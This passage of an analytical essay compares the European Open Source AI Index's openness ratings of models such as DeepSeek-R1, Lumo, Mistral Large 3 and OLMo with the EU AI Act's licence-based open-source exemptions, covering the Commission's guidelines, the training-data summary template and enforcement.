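They concluded that R1 was "at best 'open weights'", a little more open than Llama but too closed for serious auditing. They also suggested a motive, that DeepSeek's main advantage might be its carefully filtered data, so it could publish its techniques without losing that advantage as long as it kept the data private. They offered this only as a possibility, but in their conclusion they wrote without qualification that DeepSeek had "strategically obscured" key aspects of the training.

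Their finding on the licence was wrong for R1. DeepSeek had released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which the OSI approves and which allows commercial use and modification. The custom licence applied to the base model, DeepSeek-V3. By December 2025 the index's *DeepSeek-R1* entry mentioned both licences and noted that R1 "claims to be fully licensed through MIT", but it still gave DeepSeek's own agreement as the end model's licence. The difference matters to anyone building on R1, because the MIT licence doesn't cap the number of users or list forbidden purposes.

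The finding on peer review went out of date in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 that focused on how DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason. The December entry still read "No peer-reviewed paper found". Under the index's guidelines, the paper would seem to deserve at least a partial grade, since it covers a major part of the training. A partial grade is worth half a point, which would move R1 past several models close to it in the middle of the list.

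Neither correction affects the main finding. The December entry records only that the base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of Chinese and English text, and that the later training used 1.5 million examples. Releasing the weights under a permissive licence does not disclose what those texts were. Other assessors have found the same weakness across the field. The Open Data Institute in London examined 22 models for data transparency, including some that their makers called open source, and rated only five providers highly.

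### Lumo

Proton sells encrypted email and other privacy services. In July 2025 it launched Lumo, an AI assistant, claiming that its code was "fully open source", so anyone could verify that it was private and secure. Dingemanse (2025) replied that nothing about Lumo was open and called it the least open "open" assistant the European Open Source AI Index had ever included. The index's *Lumo AI* entry from that August found no weights, data, training code or documentation. It left the underlying model unidentified, noting only a trace of Mistral 7B in the web app's code.

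Proton's claim was premature even on a narrow reading. Is It Really FOSS?, a site that checks open-source claims, reports that Proton had not released the apps' code when it first made the claim. In the forum thread *Proton markets Lumo as "open source"*, a user who had asked Proton where to find the code posted the support staff's reply that the claim reflected a "long-term intention". Proton released the code for the iOS and Android apps with version 1.1, according to Engadget's *The first update for Proton's privacy-focused chatbot offers major performance improvements*.

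Proton replied to Dingemanse on the social network Bluesky that Lumo "isn't a model; it uses open models", which its privacy policy listed as Nemo, OpenHands 32B, OLMo 2 32B and Mistral Small 3. Dingemanse responded on 1 September that calling Lumo open source because Proton had published the code of its apps was like calling Windows open source because Microsoft had published the code of one small Windows program. Proton had also kept secret the instructions it gave the models and the method for choosing which of them would answer a question, so users could not know whether their answer came from OLMo or from a much less open model.

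Proton has a point about the category, because Lumo is a service built on other people's models and most of the index's criteria concern model training. Dingemanse conceded that Lumo might not be "enough of a unified system to merit inclusion". Lumo came last partly because the index graded a service as if it were a model, and partly because Proton had documented so little.

Dingemanse is more convincing on the substance. The app code lets people check how Lumo encrypts conversations on their own devices, which matters a great deal for a privacy product. But Proton has claimed more than that. Thurrott's *Proton Lumo 1.1 Amps Up the Performance, Reliability, and Accuracy* quotes a Proton representative named Maguire as saying that open code confirms nobody is using "the applications and models" to manipulate responses. Code for a phone app can't show what a model on Proton's servers is doing.

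Proton has since changed the models behind Lumo. Its privacy policy names Qwen 3.5 and GLM 5.2, among others, for Lumo 2.0, according to TechRadar's *Proton makes its Lumo privacy-first ChatGPT alternative a lot more powerful*. The August 2026 list still gives Lumo's base model as "Undisclosed". That is no longer quite accurate, although users still need to know which model has answered them.

### Mistral's choice of words

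In the Lumo post, Dingemanse wrote that the index's team had got companies such as Mistral to retreat from "open source" to the more precise "open weights". The record partly supports him. The 2024 paper quotes Mistral as boasting of "the best open source models", while *Mistral 3*, the company's announcement of its December 2025 models, describes its flagship, Mistral Large 3, as "open-weight". But Dingemanse gives no evidence that the index was the reason, and by then many other people were drawing the same distinction.

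His co-founder, Liesenfeld, was less satisfied. On the day of the release, he accused Mistral of open-washing by conflating "open-weight" with "open-source", but didn't quote an example. The two posts are compatible only if Mistral was still using both terms, in which case its retreat was incomplete. Liesenfeld's other complaint, which is easier to verify, was that Mistral had recently signed an OSI letter supporting open data and then released a model without describing its own data.

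Mistral Large 3 also shows that a licence alone counts for little in the European Open Source AI Index. Its weights are under Apache 2.0, which has none of the restrictions in Meta's licence, yet it ranks slightly below Llama 4. The index's April 2026 entry for the model reports no description of the architecture and a model card that mostly explained how to run the model, whereas Meta had documented both better. The entry's evidence link for Mistral's model card is wrong and leads to the page of a Chinese model, MiniMax-M2.5.

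## The open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which came into force in August 2024, exempts companies from some duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence. They don't have to publish their training data or training code to qualify. A licence can therefore matter more under EU law than anything else a maker discloses, whereas a permissive licence did little to improve Mistral Large 3's standing in the index.

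### What the law asks of model makers

The Act calls whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market its provider. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of the main provision, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the category that includes large language models. Article 54 adds a fifth for providers based outside the EU. Open-source releases escape three of the five, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* sets out:

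| Duty | Who it serves | Open-source release |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including how the provider trained and tested the model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Exempt |
| Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Exempt |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Rights holders | Duty applies |
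| A summary of the content used for training | The public | Duty applies |
| An authorised representative in the EU | The authorities | Exempt |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use.

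Lawmakers explained the exemptions in the recitals, the passages that precede the articles. Recital 102 treats open-source releases as already highly transparent and as good for research and economic growth. But Recital 104 says that an open-source release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or about how the maker respected copyright, so the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary still apply.

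The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). Under Recital 104, being transparent and openly licensed is not enough to excuse such a model from the duties. Publishing a very capable model's architecture does not make the model less dangerous, and authorities need documentation more when the potential harm is greater.

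Article 2(12) has a separate exemption for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply at all to systems under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 50 requires, among other things, that people can tell when they are dealing with a machine. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption "surprisingly limited". An open-source spam filter would probably keep it, while an open-source chatbot would lose it because of Article 50. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists Article 25(4), on suppliers of components for high-risk systems.

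### The 2024 paper's warning

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote before the law was final and quoted a draft from February 2024. They argued that open-source status would be valuable because it let a provider avoid burdensome documentation. If the licence alone decided the status, a company could gain this benefit by releasing little more than its weights. They therefore expected companies to lobby over the definition of open source and the template for the training summary. They wrote that what counts as a "sufficiently detailed" summary would become "a million dollar question".

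Several parts of this account do not fit the law as passed. Every provider must provide the training summary, and those without an exemption must also provide technical documentation. The paper presents the summary as a vaguer requirement that open-source providers would face "instead" of the documentation. Algolia's *Article 52c*, an undated draft with the same article number that the paper cites, already had the same structure as the final law, so a late change probably doesn't explain the mistake.

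The paper also overstates what a company gains. It lists conformity assessments and human oversight among the requirements for general-purpose AI providers, but the Act imposes those on high-risk systems, and Article 53 contains neither.

The exemption removes documentation that the public would not have seen anyway. One set of documents goes to authorities on request and the other to business customers, and Article 53 requires whoever obtains them to keep trade secrets confidential. The exemption therefore doesn't reduce the information available to independent researchers, although the paper describes it as a way to avoid scientific scrutiny.

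Authorities can still request information from an exempt provider, and the provider must still cooperate, but it has no duty to have an up-to-date account ready for them of how it trained its model. If the provider is in China or the United States, the authorities may also have no representative in Europe to contact, though the paper does not discuss this.

The central warning still holds after these corrections. Article 53(2) does not require a maker to disclose its training data, training code or instruction tuning to qualify as open source. A company can get the exemption by publishing weights under a permissive licence, with a description of the architecture and instructions for use. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse would call many such models open weights at best.

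### How the Commission filled the gap

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which releases qualify. They are not legally binding, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page states that they will guide enforcement. They describe the rights that a licence must grant, and give examples of terms that disqualify it:

- limits to non-commercial or research use
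- bans on passing on the model or its components
- extra licensing once a company exceeds a certain number of users
- separate commercial licences for particular uses

A licence may contain proportionate, non-discriminatory safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. This is hard to reconcile with another paragraph, which allows no restrictions on use beyond requiring attribution and sharing under comparable terms. Developers who use responsible-AI licences can't be sure which paragraph applies to them.

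The provider must not charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets this broadly. It counts a model as monetised if users can reach it only through the provider's own website and must pay or see advertisements there. Collecting personal data in exchange for access also counts, unless the data is used only for the model's security. Selling optional support or a premium version alongside a free model is allowed.

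These conditions are stricter on licences than Meta would have liked, which counts against the fear that companies would write the definition themselves. The guidelines add no conditions about data to the exemption. The Commission addressed data in the template for the training summary, which open-source providers must also follow.

As predicted, many groups tried to influence the template. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a first consultation drew over 430 responses, and 111 stakeholders commented on a later version. Participants included model providers and rights holders, whose interests conflict, and the template looks like a compromise. Providers must name large public datasets, describe the data they scraped from the web, and list the top 10 percent of scraped domains by amount of content. Smaller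 companies may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains. Providers must also state whether they trained on users' data or on other models' output.

Providers may keep the exact mixture of training data secret and give its total size only within very broad ranges, and they need not identify individual works. An author could learn from the summary that a company scraped a certain website, but not whether it used a particular article.

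A completed template would still reveal far more than most low-ranked makers in the index have disclosed. It would probably earn at least a partial grade for training data, since the index gives credit for a list of sources.

Few companies had completed a public summary of their training content by January 2026, five months after the duty took effect. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, first searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then used the index to look for other providers, and assessed five documents using 242 questions. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss model near the top of the index, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

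Microsoft's Phi-4 came last, with a D and an F. In its document, Microsoft answered the question about public data by saying that it follows all laws on personal information. The document resembled the template but was not labelled a public summary, so Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft had meant it as one.

At that point the AI Office could not yet penalise anyone. The Commission has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have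 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, did not change these rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers separated it from the broader Digital Omnibus package, which also proposes changes to data protection law, and passed it quickly to postpone the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission marks the Omnibus's changes in its online text of the Act, and it marks none in Article 53. However, the Omnibus added two banned practices to Article 5, which should slightly narrow the separate exemption for open-source systems.

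### Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo under the law

The three models below show how far the legal test and the index's ranking can differ. The legal answers are based on applying the Commission's guidelines to the models' licences, and are not official decisions.

| | Llama 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
| Licence qualifies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation duties | Apply | Probably lifted | Probably lifted |
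| Copyright policy and training summary | Required | Required | Required |
| Index rank, August 2026 | 86th | 66th | 4th |

Llama 4 fails most clearly because of its cap of 700 million monthly users, which is almost exactly the Commission's example of a disqualifying term. The personal information that Meta required before a download may count as payment, and the exclusion of Europeans conflicts with the requirement that anyone interested can get the model. The licence would not have mattered for the largest version of Llama 3.1, because Meta reported training it with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold for systemic risk.

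If a maker clearly rules out all distribution and use of its model in the EU, the European Commission treats the company that brings a product containing the model to Europe as the provider. Meta might try to argue that this rule relieves it of its duties. But Llama's licence may not go far enough, because it excludes only people and companies based in Europe, and an American company could still sell Europeans a product built on Llama.

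Meta also declined to sign the Code of Practice, according to the headline of PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*. The code is a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Because Meta didn't sign, it must show how it complies by other means and can expect more requests for information.

DeepSeek-R1's MIT licence grants all the rights the exemption requires, and the company's paid API does not disqualify the model because anyone can download it for free. The model also seems to be below the threshold for systemic risk. A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters used per token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek's base model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations,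 a third of the threshold. Later training adds to this, but probably not enough to reach the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

R1's documentation may fall short of the guidelines, which require public information about a model's limitations. The index's team found none in the model card, but DeepSeek's technical paper discusses some, such as a tendency to mix languages, so the gap is probably small.

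OLMo qualifies for the same exemption, although Ai2 has also published its data and code. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, mentions exemptions from the Act for models developed for research, but it seems doubtful that these cover a model that anyone may use commercially. If the Act does apply, Ai2 must still fill in the Commission's template for any version released since August 2025, even though outsiders can inspect the data.

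The law therefore treats R1 and OLMo alike, though they are 62 places apart in the index, but treats R1 differently from Llama 4, which is only 20 places lower. The use restrictions on BLOOMZ's weights could disqualify it from the exemption, even though it ranks third and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use it as their example of real openness.

### A licence test or a graded one

The case for the law's approach is mainly practical. A developer can read a licence before releasing a model and know fairly well whether the model qualifies, without waiting for an assessor to grade the documentation. The index's criteria changed after 2024, and companies would struggle to plan around a legal status that might change with them. The European Open Source AI Index warns that developers may claim exemptions unintentionally because the meaning of openness is unclear, and a simple test reduces that risk.

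Other parts of the guidelines also keep the burden on small developers low. Someone who modifies an existing model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most of the fine-tuning behind models in the index probably took far less than that, so the makers of those models have no obligations under Article 53. Those who do become providers have to document only their own changes.

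Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object to judging openness by a single feature. They suggest that regulators could divide a graded openness score into classes, like the EU's energy labels for household appliances. Developers would then have a reason to disclose more than the minimum. The Act gives no such incentive, since Ai2, which publishes OLMo's data, gets no more relief than DeepSeek, which withholds R1's.

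The licence test seems the better choice for the exemption. The stakes are modest, because the exemption spares the provider only documents that authorities and business customers would have read. Under a total score, a company with good documentation could also qualify for the exemption even if its licence barred competitors from using the model.

Grading is more useful for the training summary, because the law requires "sufficiently detailed" information and the quality can vary as widely as it did between Apertus and Phi-4. Blankvoort and colleagues show how this could work with their letter grades, and they offer their method to the AI Office.

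No EU body is known to use the index. The index's website names no EU body that does, and the Commission's guidance on open-source licences does not mention the index. The closest link so far is that academic researchers looking for training summaries used the index to find models that the Act covers.
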